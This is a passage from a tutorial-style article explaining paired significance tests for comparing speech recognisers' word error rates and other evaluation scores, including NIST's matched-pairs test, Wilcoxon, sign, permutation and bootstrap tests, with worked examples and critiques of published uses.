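The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. W is a z-score, like the one in McNemar's test, and is the same statistic as in a paired t-test. If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, W approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so the same cut-off of 1.96 applies.

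In the example, the four differences add up to 1, so the mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 1.75, −1.25, −1.25 and 0.75, and their squares add up to 6.75. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 / √4 = 0.75, and W = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. The two-sided p-value is 0.74, so this fragment provides no evidence that either system is better.

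Jurafsky and Martin's formula for a one-sided test uses the absolute value of W, so a large difference in the wrong direction would count as a success. A test of whether B makes fewer errors than A should use W with its sign and count only large positive values.

### Why four segments are too few

Jurafsky and Martin say that the normal approximation needs more than about 50 segments. With only four, the standard deviation is a very rough estimate, and when it is too small, W is too large. Even if the differences were exactly normal and the two systems equally good, W would fall outside ±1.96 about 14% of the time with four segments. With 50 segments, this happens about 5.6% of the time, which is close enough to 5% for most purposes.

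Real differences are also far from normally distributed. They are whole numbers, mostly small, with an occasional large one where a recogniser did very badly on a segment. Their average is close to normally distributed when there are many segments, but not when there are only four. Even a count of 50 segments can overstate the amount of evidence, because segments on which both systems make the same number of errors add to n but provide very little information. If only a handful of segments differ, that limits how large W can be.

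### A zero mean is the same as equal word error rates

The test is about errors per segment, but the published scores are errors per word. The two are easy to connect. Every error lies in some segment, so the Z values add up to A's total errors minus B's. Dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript gives the difference in WER:

WER of A − WER of B = (n × mean of Z) / (words in the correct transcript)

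Both WERs have the same denominator, so they are equal exactly when the mean of Z is zero. In the example, A makes four errors and B makes three on 14 words, so their WERs are 28.6% and 21.4%. The difference is 7.1 percentage points, which equals the number of segments times the mean of Z, divided by the number of words (4 × 0.25 / 14).

The same conversion gives a standard error for the difference in WER. For large n, it is the standard deviation of Z times √n, divided by the number of words. In the example, this is 1.5 × 2 / 14, or 21 points, which is three times the difference itself, though the example is too small for a trustworthy interval. On a real test set, this standard error is worth reporting beside the p-value because it shows how large or small the true difference might be.

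### McNemar's test as a special case

The formula for W can be rewritten in a way that shows which segments matter. Let S be the sum of the Z values and Q the sum of their squares. Then

W = S / √( (Q − S²/n) × n/(n − 1) )

For the textbook example, S = 1 and Q = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, so W is again 1 / √9 = 0.33. When n is large and the two systems are close, the corrections have little effect, so W is approximately S / √Q. A segment with a difference of zero adds nothing to S or Q.

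If the two systems' error counts differ by at most one on every segment, S is *b* − *c* and Q is *b* + *c*, where *b* is the number of segments on which A makes one more error than B, and *c* is the number on which B makes one more than A. The ratio S / √Q is then (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*), the z-score from McNemar's test. For the earlier example with 1,000 items and disagreements that split 30 to 10, W is 3.18 and McNemar's z is 3.16. They differ slightly because of the S²/n term, since McNemar's test calculates the variance assuming a true difference of zero, while the matched-pairs test uses the observed mean.

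The two tests give different results when some segments have larger differences. A segment with four more errors for A adds 4 to S but 16 to Q. Ten such segments add 40 to S, as do forty segments with one more error for A, but the ten are weaker evidence because ten lucky or unlucky segments are more likely to occur by chance than forty.

### NIST's software

If researchers had each programmed the test themselves, small differences in alignment or segmentation would have made their results hard to compare. Pallett, Fisher and Fiscus (1990) announced a standard tool with two significance tests so that all system developers could use the same version. They also studied a way of aligning transcripts that looks for the most phonologically plausible alignment instead of the one with the lowest penalty for word errors. The choice of alignment can affect the test because it can move errors, and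 with them the segment boundaries.

The matched-pairs test became known by the name it has in NIST's software, MAPSSWE, for Matched-Pair Sentence-Segment Word Error. It is part of SCTK, a scoring toolkit that NIST still distributes. One program in the toolkit, sclite, aligns each system's output with the correct transcript and calculates the WER. A second program reads these alignments and compares the systems. Its manual, NIST's *sc_stats*, lists five tests, four of which form the standard set:

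| Test | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs (MAPSSWE) | Number of word errors in each segment |
| McNemar's | Whether each sentence is entirely right |
| Sign | Which system has the lower WER for each speaker |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The same, but larger differences count for more |

The fifth is an analysis of variance by ranks. The user can request a detailed analysis of each pair of systems or one table that combines the results of all the tests.

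*Scoring*, a tutorial from the Institute for Signal and Information Processing (ISIP), compares two recognisers. One used models of speech sounds that account for neighbouring sounds only within a word, and the other's models also accounted for sounds across word boundaries. The user runs sclite on both outputs and then passes the alignments to sc_stats, which performs a two-sided test. The tutorial stresses that the segments are specific to the pair of systems. The software therefore has to segment the transcript again for each new pair, and comparing six systems requires fifteen segmentations of the same speech.

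The combined table has a row and a column for each system. If a test finds no significant difference between two systems, the software prints "same" in the cell where they meet. Otherwise it prints the name of the system with the lower error rate. The table is easy to read, but "same" can mislead, because the test set may just have been too small to show a difference. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1993) went further in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, describing the null hypothesis as "valid" in such cases.

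### Which gaps counted as significant?

Pallett and colleagues' report covers the tests of November 1992, in which several laboratories transcribed people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. On the version with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the baseline systems had WERs from 15.2% to 27.8%. Carnegie Mellon's had the lowest. In the format of NIST's table, its comparisons with three competitors came out like this:

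| Carnegie Mellon compared with | Matched pairs | McNemar's | Sign | Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Systems | CMU | CMU | CMU | CMU |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | CMU | CMU | CMU | CMU |
| BBN | CMU | same | same | same |

Pallett and colleagues concluded that the difference between Carnegie Mellon and BBN was very small. The pattern of test results only weakly supports this, because it depends on how much data each test uses as well as on the size of the difference. No test set in that round had more than 12 speakers, so the sign and Wilcoxon tests had at most 12 numbers to compare. McNemar's test had a few hundred sentences, but used only whether each had any errors. The matched-pairs test used every word error, so it could detect a smaller difference than the others, provided that the segments were independent.

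On the easier version with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, Carnegie Mellon's baseline WER was 6.9%, and the other five systems had WERs as high as 15.0%. Carnegie Mellon's system was significantly better than each of the five on all four tests, using 310 utterances by 12 speakers. In a separate evaluation on spoken questions about air travel, BBN's recogniser had the lowest WER, 4.3%. It was significantly better than five of its six competitors on all four tests, but three of the four showed no significant difference between it and Carnegie Mellon's.

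By the end of the decade, the test sets were larger and the speech was harder to recognise. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) describes tests on two sets of news broadcasts, each about an hour and a half long. The best recogniser with no limit on computing time had a WER of 13.5%, compared with 16.1% for the best one that took less than ten times the length of the recording.

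At an assumed 170 words a minute, three hours of news contain about 30,000 words. A gap of 2.6 points therefore means that the faster system made about 780 more errors than the slower one, out of nearly 9,000 between them. Since W is roughly S / √Q, it would stay below 1.96 only if Q were above about 158,000. Even if the two systems had no errors in common, Q could be that large only if one system typically made 18 more errors than the other in a segment. Segments are usually a few words long, so chance variation between independent segments cannot plausibly explain the gap.

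Much smaller gaps could also be significant on this material. Suppose two leading recognisers differed by one error in 3,000 segments and by two errors in another 500. Q would then be 3,000 + 500 × 4 = 5,000, and W would pass 1.96 once one system had about 140 more errors than the other, or just under half a point of WER. A difference of a tenth of a point between two systems near 13.5% would be about 30 errors, far too few to be significant.

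The best WER the year before had been 16.2%, so it fell by 2.7 points in a year. That is about the same as the gap between the slow and fast systems, but the matched-pairs test cannot compare those two scores because they come from different recordings. Some of the improvement could be due to easier broadcasts. NIST took one of the two 1998 sets from the same period as the previous year's material, which makes the comparison fairer but does not provide matched pairs.

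### Boundaries that depend on the results

The matched-pairs test uses the recognisers' results to divide the recording into segments, whereas in most experiments the researcher chooses the units before seeing the results. A segment ends where both recognisers got the words right, so a different pair of recognisers would produce different segments from the same recording.

In an extreme case from the air travel test, one laboratory submitted an incomplete system that rejected every utterance, so its WER was 100%, all deletions. In any comparison with this system, the two systems have no correct words in common, so every segment is a whole utterance. A comparison of two good recognisers on the same speech would have many short segments, most with only one or two errors.

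The difficulty of the speech has a similar effect. Jurafsky and Martin give typical recent WERs of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. If errors were independent and each affected a single word, two recognisers with a WER of 1.4% would both get two neighbouring words right about 95% of the time, compared with about 31% at a WER of 25.5%. Segments in the dinner-party recordings would therefore merge into long ones, while the audiobook segments would mostly contain a single error.

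Although the boundaries depend on the results, they do not favour either system. The rule treats A and B alike, so swapping their transcripts would leave every boundary in place and only reverse the sign of each Z. The boundaries also cannot change the total difference, S, because each error is counted once wherever the transcript is cut.

The placement of the cuts affects the test only through Q, which is used to estimate chance variation. Suppose A makes two more errors than B in one segment and one more in the next. These segments add 2² + 1² = 5 to Q if they are kept separate, but 3² = 9 if they are combined. If the second difference is −1 instead of 1, the separate segments still add 5 but the combined segment adds only 1. If the differences in neighbouring segments are unrelated, such cases balance out on average and the cut does not bias Q. If they tend to have the same sign, short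 segments make Q too small and W too large.

For example, suppose every utterance has two segments, each with a difference of plus or minus one, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The true variance of an utterance's total difference is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, but the test with short segments treats them as independent and uses 2. W is then too large by a factor of √1.5, or 1.22, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 11%. The main objection to the boundary rule is therefore that two correct words may not make the segments independent.

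### How long should a segment be?

Jurafsky and Martin justify the short segments by saying that speech recognisers tend to use trigram language models. This is out of date for many current recognisers, as other parts of the same chapter make clear. In an attention-based encoder-decoder such as OpenAI's Whisper, one part of the network processes the entire stretch of audio. Another part then produces the transcript one piece at a time, using that audio and everything it has produced so far. A wrong word at the start of an utterance can therefore affect a word at the end, however many correct words lie between them. Whisper can also take earlier text as input, so a mistake can carry over from one stretch of audio to the next.

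Other designs depend on earlier output in different ways. A recogniser based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) chooses an output for each short slice of audio without using its other outputs, so one wrong choice does not directly cause another. But Jurafsky and Martin note that such a system needs a separate language model to work well, and this makes the outputs depend on each other again. The RNN-Transducer, a design for live transcription, has a component that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. None of these designs gives a general reason to expect the effect of a mistake to end after two correct words.

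Even with trigram models, the argument covered only one source of dependence. A cold, a strong accent or a passing lorry can affect a whole utterance, including the segments on both sides of two correct words. Pairing removes part of this problem, because a noise that causes both systems the same number of extra errors cancels in Z. Pairing doesn't help if one system copes with the noise better than the other, because the differences then have the same sign throughout the utterance and short segments give too large a W.

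The simplest remedy is to use whole utterances as segments, which Jurafsky and Martin's definition allows. They prefer many short segments because these make the normal approximation more accurate and the test more powerful, but the gain in power is smaller than this suggests. If the short segments within an utterance are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the utterance's total difference, so W stays about the same when they are combined. The main drawback of using whole utterances is a less precise estimate of the variance, which hardly matters with a few hundred utterances. With 310 utterances, as in the November 1992 test, the exact cut-off for normally distributed differences is 1.97 instead of 1.96.

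Using whole utterances as segments is a drawback when the test set has only 30 or 40 long utterances, because n stays below 50. Cutting them into short segments can bring n above 50, but this adds no independent evidence if the errors within an utterance are related. For a modern recogniser and a test set of reasonable size, whole utterances are the safer choice. Running the test both ways is a useful check. If W falls sharply when the segments become whole utterances, the differences between the systems tended to have the same sign within an utterance, and the larger value of W is unreliable.

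Whole utterances are not always independent either. In 2002, the Institute for Signal and Information Processing warned against treating them as independent when they come from a discussion in which one utterance responds to another. In a recorded meeting, a recogniser that carries text forward can repeat a misspelt name for an hour, and the whole recording may then be the smallest segment that can safely be treated as independent. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2020) points out that utterances by one speaker can be dependent even when their content is unrelated. Some test sets therefore need segments larger than the utterance.

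## How do the other paired tests differ?

The matched-pairs test uses the difference in error counts on each segment, and the other common paired tests start from the same kind of data. The tests differ in how much of the information in each difference they use and in how they calculate what chance alone could produce. These choices hardly matter when items are simply right or wrong, but they can change the conclusion for error counts and other graded scores.

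Here is an invented test set of twelve utterances, each 20 words long:

| Utterance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Errors by B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −5 |

A makes 30 errors on 240 words and B makes 19, so their WERs are 12.5% and 7.9%. B is slightly better on eleven utterances and much worse on one. P-values are two-sided unless noted otherwise, and all five tests assume that the utterances are independent.

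### The sign test

The sign test's null hypothesis is that each system is equally likely to have the lower error count on an utterance where the counts differ. The test drops ties and counts how many utterances each system wins. Here B wins 11 and A wins one. The chance of a split at least that lopsided in 12 tosses of a fair coin is 2 × (1 + 12) / 4,096, or 0.006. This is the exact McNemar test with wins in place of right answers.

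The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so B's five extra errors on utterance 12 count no more than A's one extra error on utterance 1. Sometimes the experimenter wants this. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, uses McNemar's test for whether an agent solved a task and the sign test for a partial score between zero and one. Its hypothesis, fixed beforehand, was about which set-up would do better on more tasks, not by how much. The paper reports average scores separately to show the size of the effect.

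### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon's 1945 test replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and gives tied differences the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example, the six differences of 1 occupy ranks 1 to 6, so each gets 3.5. The five differences of 2 occupy ranks 7 to 11, so each gets 9. The difference of −5 gets rank 12.

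The test then adds up the ranks for each system's wins, which gives 66 for B and 12 for A. The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so that a difference of 3 is as likely as −3. Each rank is then equally likely to go to either system. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to assign the twelve ranks, and 48 of them give A a total of 12 or less. Doubling this gives a p-value of 96 / 4,096, or 0.023.

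A's single win now counts for more than it did in the sign test, but still not for much. Its difference of 5 gets a rank of 12, which is only a third larger than the rank of 9 for a difference of 2, although the difference is two and a half times as large.

### The paired t-test

The null hypothesis of the paired t-test is that the average difference across the whole population of utterances is zero. The test divides the observed average by its standard error. Here the average is 11 / 12 = 0.92, the standard deviation is 1.93 and the standard error is 1.93 / √12 = 0.56, so t = 1.65. The Gillick–Cox test uses the same calculation but compares the result with the normal distribution, which would give a p-value of 0.10. The t-test uses the t distribution, whose wider tails allow for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only twelve numbers, and gives a p-value of 0.13.

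The t-test uses the full size of every difference. As Urbano (2026) points out in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, it only needs the average difference to be close to normally distributed, and for most data it is once there are enough items. Twelve items are too few to rely on this, especially with one difference as extreme as −5. Textbooks usually state a stricter requirement than the test needs, that the differences themselves follow a normal distribution, which error counts never do.

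### The permutation test

The null hypothesis of the permutation test, also called the randomisation test, is that A and B are interchangeable, so on any utterance each transcript could just as well have come from the other system. Swapping the labels on an utterance only changes the sign of its difference. The test therefore goes through every combination of signs, adds up the differences each time, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

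The observed total is 11. Of the 4,096 combinations, 688 give a total at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 0.17. This differs from the t-test's p-value partly because the data are coarse, with 334 of the 688 combinations giving a total of exactly 11 or −11. Counting those at half weight, as in the mid-p version of McNemar's test, gives a p-value of 0.13.

With 50 items there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, too many to list, so the software tries a random sample, a method called approximate randomisation. *evalci* lists every combination for up to 12 items and samples beyond that. Computing time is rarely a problem. *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) reports a program that tried more than 500,000 combinations a second on 50 items.

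Smucker and colleagues also point out that the sign and Wilcoxon tests are themselves permutation tests. The sign test flips the signs of wins and the Wilcoxon test flips the signs of ranks, whereas the test above flips the signs of the differences in errors. Wilcoxon's use of ranks saved a lot of arithmetic in 1945, but computers make that saving unnecessary.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap simulates drawing a new test set. It draws twelve utterances at random from the original twelve, putting each one back before the next draw, so one utterance may turn up three times and another not at all. Each drawn utterance keeps both of its error counts, which preserves the pairing. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the total difference varies from one simulated test set to the next.

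These totals are centred on the observed difference of 11. Calculating a p-value requires their distribution under the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero. The usual solution is to subtract 11 from every total and find the fraction of shifted totals that are at least 11 away from zero. For the twelve utterances, this p-value is 0.07, and nearly all of it comes from draws that include utterance 12 three or more times.

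The bootstrap assumes that the test set represents the population well, and that the distribution would keep its shape if the true difference were zero. Both assumptions are doubtful with twelve items. The bootstrap also slightly underestimates the variance on small sets, because it treats the sample as the whole population. With twelve items, the standard error is about 4% too small.

### One bad utterance can reverse the result

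Now suppose that B returns nothing for utterance 12. It then makes 20 deletions instead of five errors, and the difference becomes −20. B's total rises to 34 errors, compared with A's 30, so A now has the lower pooled WER, at 12.5% against 14.2%.

| Test | What it keeps of each difference | p-value with −5 | p-value with −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Direction | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Wilcoxon | Direction and rank | 0.023 | 0.023 |
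| Bootstrap | Full size | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Paired t | Full size | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Permutation | Full size | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The sign and Wilcoxon p-values don't change, because B still wins eleven utterances and the one it loses already had the highest rank. B is still significantly better by both tests, although it now makes more errors. The difference is not significant by the other three tests. Someone correcting the transcripts by hand cares about the total number of errors, so a p-value of 0.006 in B's favour would badly mislead them. The sign test would be more relevant to someone who wants to know which system is more likely to do better on the next utterance.

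Sentence length is another reason a Wilcoxon test on per-sentence error rates can disagree with the pooled WER. One error in a two-word reply gives an error rate of 50%, while eight errors in a 40-word sentence give 20%. The test ranks the short reply higher, but the long sentence adds eight times as many errors to the pooled WER.

Speech researchers do use the test this way. In *Whisper-LM*, de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's Whisper further on each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, then combined it with a separate language model. They reported pooled WERs but ran the Wilcoxon test on per-sentence WERs. For the medium-sized model on one Catalan test set of 16,380 recordings, adding the language model changed the WER from 5.40% to 5.41%, which they marked as significant at p < 0.001. If the recordings average ten words, that change is about 16 errors among nearly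 9,000.

That p-value cannot be evidence of a change in the pooled WER. The language model may have fixed single errors in many sentences and added many errors to a few, as in the invented example. The opposite pattern would also fit, since de Zuazo and colleagues do not state which version the test favoured. On a Galician test set, adding the language model raised the WER of Whisper's largest first-generation model from 10.60% to 10.82%, again with p < 0.001. A reader who takes the significance mark as support for the method could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect.

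They also used the Wilcoxon test on whole test sets. When they combined Whisper with a large language model instead, the WER fell in all 84 combinations of twelve test sets and seven model sizes, giving a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The improvement is consistent, but the test assumes that the 84 results are independent, even though the seven sizes are versions of the same model and were tested on the same recordings.

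### Why skewed differences matter

De Zuazo and colleagues chose the Wilcoxon test because it does not assume a normal distribution, so they thought it suited skewed data. Urbano argues that it fails on skewed data. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 18 described tests of this type as making no assumptions, or at least none about the distribution. But the Wilcoxon test does assume symmetry when used to compare averages.

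Urbano simulated differences whose true average was zero but whose distribution was skewed, and counted how often each test gave a false alarm at the 5% level:

| Number of items | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

More data make the problem worse. If there are no ties, the Wilcoxon statistic is equivalent to counting the pairs of differences that have a positive sum, including each difference paired with itself. Suppose B usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, so that the average difference is zero. Most pairs then have a positive sum, and a larger sample gives stronger evidence of this, so the p-value shrinks even though the averages are equal. The t-test doesn't have this problem, because the average of a large sample is close to normally distributed even if the individual differences are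 skewed.

Urbano examined 53,703 comparisons between search systems to check whether real data are skewed enough for this to matter. The differences were much more skewed than symmetric distributions would produce. The t-test's false-alarm rate also rose, to about 10%, with 50 items and the most extreme skew, which only about one comparison in a thousand reached.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilcoxon test for numerical scores in small evaluations of language models, partly because the test is slightly more cautious when there are few items. In the paper's simulations, both the Wilcoxon test and the t-test kept false alarms under control and had good power. The paper conflicts with Urbano less than their advice suggests, because the false alarms Urbano found are rare when there are few items or the skew is mild. A simulation also cannot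 reveal the problem if it makes two systems "equal" by giving them interchangeable scores, since the differences are then symmetric. For a test set of several hundred items or more, Urbano's case against the Wilcoxon test is convincing.

### How often do the tests disagree?

Smucker and colleagues ran all five tests on real results from TREC, NIST's series of search system evaluations. In one comparison on 50 search topics, the two systems had average scores of 0.258 and 0.206. The p-values were 0.011 for the bootstrap, 0.014 for the permutation test, 0.015 for the t-test, 0.056 for Wilcoxon and 0.32 for the sign test. This order is almost the reverse of the one in the invented example. The better system won on only 29 of the 50 topics, but its wins were larger than its losses, so the tests that discard the size of the differences left out most of the evidence.

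They then compared the tests on nearly 12,000 pairs of systems, leaving out pairs so different that every test gave a p-value below 0.0001. The p-values from the t-test, the permutation test and the bootstrap typically differed by about 0.01. Wilcoxon p-values differed from those three by about 0.15, and sign-test p-values by about 0.26. The bootstrap's p-values tended to be a little too small. *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, by Smucker, Allan and Carterette, reports that the three tests that agreed on 50 topics agree less with fewer topics, down to ten.

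In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for programs that translate, summarise, caption images or hold conversations. They tested 73,471 pairs of systems, scored by 18 automatic measures that were standard before the current generation of language models. The paired t-test found a significant difference in 41% of pairs, Wilcoxon in 40% and the sign test in 35%. Mood's median test, which ignores the pairing, found one in only 21%. Where Mood's test found a difference, the t-test agreed 98% of the time and the sign test 89%.

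Two tests can have similar totals and still favour different systems. In about 9% of pairs, the system with the higher average won on fewer items, and in 40% of the evaluations the overall winner depended on which criterion was used. Peyrard and colleagues recommend ranking systems by wins, because a few extreme scores can distort an average. They argue that if rare hard items matter, the test set should contain more of them. Their advice is reasonable when an extreme score is an artefact of the scoring measure. But when a speech recogniser drops a 20-word utterance, the missing words are real errors, and a ranking by wins counts them as a single loss.

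The tests almost completely agree when every item is either right or wrong. All the non-zero differences then have the same size, so ranking them adds nothing, and the exact versions of the sign, Wilcoxon and permutation tests all become the exact McNemar test. The bootstrap is also very close, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that it differs from the sign test only because the sign test calculates its variance from an even split of wins instead of the observed one. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) mostly ranks models by accuracy. It replaced the t-test with Wilcoxon and obtained the same ranges of possible ranks, except when it compared averages for whole subjects instead of single questions.

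### F-scores and other ratios

Some measures are not averages over items, so there is no list of differences to test. A common example is the F-score for programs that search a text for something, such as names or grammatical relations. Recall is the share of the correct items that the program finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. The F-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

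Unlike WER, precision has a different denominator for each system, because each reports a different number of findings.

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, showed how to test such measures by randomisation. One example compares two methods on a text with 103 grammatical relations to find:

| | Correct findings | False findings | Recall | Precision | F-score |
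|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method I | 47 | 48 | 45.6% | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| Method II | 25 | 14 | 24.3% | 64.1% | 35.2% |

The two methods shared 24 findings, of which 19 were correct. Another 86 findings came from only one method. If the methods were interchangeable, each of the 86 could equally well have come from the other one. Yeh's program therefore assigned each of them to a method at random, recalculated both F-scores, and repeated this 1,048,576 times. In 14,794 of the trials, method I's lead was at least as large as the real 12.3 points. The one-sided p-value is

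(14,794 + 1) / (1,048,576 + 1) = 0.014

Adding one to both numbers counts the real result as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be exactly zero.

Yeh mainly argued against tests that treat two systems' results as independent. On the same precision figures, a chi-square test, which assumes independence, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while a two-sided randomisation test gave one below 0.04. To check whether the assumption was ever reasonable, Yeh measured the correlation between systems' results on the same items. For two quite different methods, it was between 0.29 and 0.53 in nine of ten comparisons. For variants of one method, it was positive in all 40 comparisons and at least 0.5 in 37. With a correlation of 0.5, a test that assumes independence requires a difference 41% larger than necessary to reach significance. Yeh's randomisation test accounts for this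 correlation, but still assumes that the 86 findings are independent of one another, which may not be true of several findings in one sentence.

### The probability of improvement

Speech researchers often use the bootstrap without calculating a p-value. This practice owes much to Maximilian Bisani and Hermann Ney, who in 2004 described a simple procedure in *Bootstrap Estimates for Confidence Intervals in ASR Performance Evaluation*. For a test set of 310 sentences, it has four steps:

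1. Draw 310 sentences at random, with replacement.
2. Add up each system's errors on those sentences, divide by the number of words in their correct transcripts, and subtract one WER from the other.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

The procedure needs no formula for the variance and gives results in points of WER. It can draw whole speakers instead of sentences. This accounts for one speaker's sentences tending to be easy or hard together, but leaves fewer units to draw from. Bisani and Ney also reported the share of resampled test sets on which the new system had the lower WER, which they called the probability of improvement.

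A probability of improvement of 95% is weaker evidence than a two-sided p-value of 0.05. If the draws roughly follow a normal distribution, 95% means that the observed gain is 1.64 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10. A probability of 82% corresponds to 0.36, and neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The probability of improvement is the share of draws that fall on a given side of zero, where the draws are centred on the observed difference, while a p-value uses a distribution centred on zero. When two systems are equally good, the probability of improvement is roughly equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%. It therefore reaches 82% or more about 18% of the time, and favours the other system as strongly in another 18% of cases.

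If the bootstrap distribution is symmetric, subtracting the probability of improvement from 100% gives approximately the one-sided p-value. Otherwise the result can be far off. In the version of the twelve invented utterances where the last difference is −5, the probability of improvement is 93%, which converts to a one-sided p-value of 0.07, but the shifted bootstrap gives 0.003. They differ because the distribution has a long tail on the side where utterance 12 is drawn repeatedly, and the two calculations use opposite tails. Neither p-value is reliable with so few utterances.

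Bisani and Ney's probability of improvement measures how stable the result is when the choice of sentences changes. It is not the probability that the new system is better, which would also depend on how plausible an improvement was before the test. The measure is most informative alongside the confidence interval.

### Which test suits which measure?

Researchers often choose a test carelessly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 180 experimental papers from a leading conference in 2017. Only 63 reported a significance test, and 21 of those did not name it.

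Their own guide recommends permutation tests and the bootstrap when the distribution is unknown, except on very large data sets, where it recommends the sign or Wilcoxon test to save computing time. That exception is hard to defend for graded scores, because computing time was already plentiful in 2007 and Urbano's results show that the Wilcoxon test is least reliable on large data sets. Smucker and colleagues give a better rule, which is to test the quantity that the paper reports.

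| Reported measure | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Share of items right or wrong | McNemar's test, in its mid-p or exact version |
| WER | Matched-pairs test or paired t-test on error counts per utterance, or a permutation test on total errors |
| Average of a graded score, such as marks out of ten | Paired t-test or permutation test |
| Number of items on which each system did better | Sign test |
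| F-score or another ratio with different denominators | Permutation test that recalculates the measure each time |
| Confidence interval for almost any of these | Paired bootstrap, if the test set is not small |

For WER, the tests in the second row usually agree when there are at least a few hundred independent utterances. If they disagree, a few utterances are probably responsible, and you will learn more from reading those transcripts than from running another test.

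## How small can the p-value get?

The p-value floor is the smallest p-value a test can return on given data, however one-sided the result. For tests based on coin tosses, it depends only on how often the two systems disagree.

### When every disagreement favours one system

Suppose the systems disagree on m items and B is right on all of them. This is like m coin tosses that all come up heads, so the two-sided p-value is as low as it can be:

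p-value floor = 2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 2¹⁻ᵐ

With five disagreements, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so a result at the 0.05 level requires at least six, which can give 0.031. Reaching 0.01 requires at least eight (0.0078), and reaching 0.001 requires at least eleven (0.00098).

The smallest p-value the exact McNemar test can give is 2 / 2ᵐ, where m is the number of nonzero differences, and the sign, Wilcoxon and exact permutation tests have the same minimum. The sign test does the same calculation as the exact McNemar test. The permutation test goes through all 2ᵐ combinations of signs. If every observed difference favours B, only the observed combination and its mirror image have a total that far from zero, so the p-value is 2 / 2ᵐ whatever the sizes of the differences. The Wilcoxon test does the same with ranks in place of the differences.

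The tests give different p-values once A wins a single item. If B wins seven of eight disagreements, the sign test gives 0.070. With no tied differences, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.016 if B's one loss is the smallest of the eight differences in magnitude, and 0.20 if it is the largest.

The smallest possible p-value for the mid-p test is (1/2)ᵐ, half that of the two-sided exact test, so a result can reach the 0.05 level with five disagreements. A one-sided exact test has the same minimum as the mid-p test.

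A finer score can lower the smallest possible p-value without new data. Two recognisers may disagree on only four of 20 words, but their confidence will differ on nearly all of them. Marcus's version of the sign test uses this confidence, and having 20 differences instead of four lowers the minimum p-value from 0.125 to 0.000002. However, it tests a different null hypothesis, because a recogniser can be more confident in its correct answers and still make just as many errors.

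### Ten speakers, or four

NIST's versions of the sign and Wilcoxon tests compare WERs speaker by speaker, so the number of speakers determines the smallest possible p-value. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994), the two main test sets each had 200 utterances by ten speakers, which gives a minimum p-value of 0.002. Another set, for recognisers that adapt to a speaker during testing, had 400 utterances but only four speakers. Its minimum was 0.125, so exact versions of the two tests could not have found a significant difference, however much the recognisers differed. Pallett and colleagues concluded that larger test sets would have been more informative, especially for the sign and Wilcoxon tests.

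With ten speakers and no ties, a sign test result is significant only if one system wins on at least nine speakers (p = 0.021), since eight wins give p = 0.11. Two laboratories compared their baseline recognisers with versions that had no restrictions on training data or language model. Relative WER fell by 13.9% at BBN and 9.8% at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Only Lincoln's smaller improvement was significant on the sign test, although both were significant on NIST's other three tests. Lincoln's gain must have been more consistent from speaker to speaker.

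The lowest possible p-value shows that every disagreement went the same way, but not how large the differences were. BBN also tested a method of adapting its recogniser to non-native speakers, using 40 sample sentences from each. The WER for ten such speakers fell from 32.0% to 14.5%. With ten speakers, the sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.002, however large the improvement, and it would give 0.002 even if every speaker's WER had fallen by only a tenth of a point.

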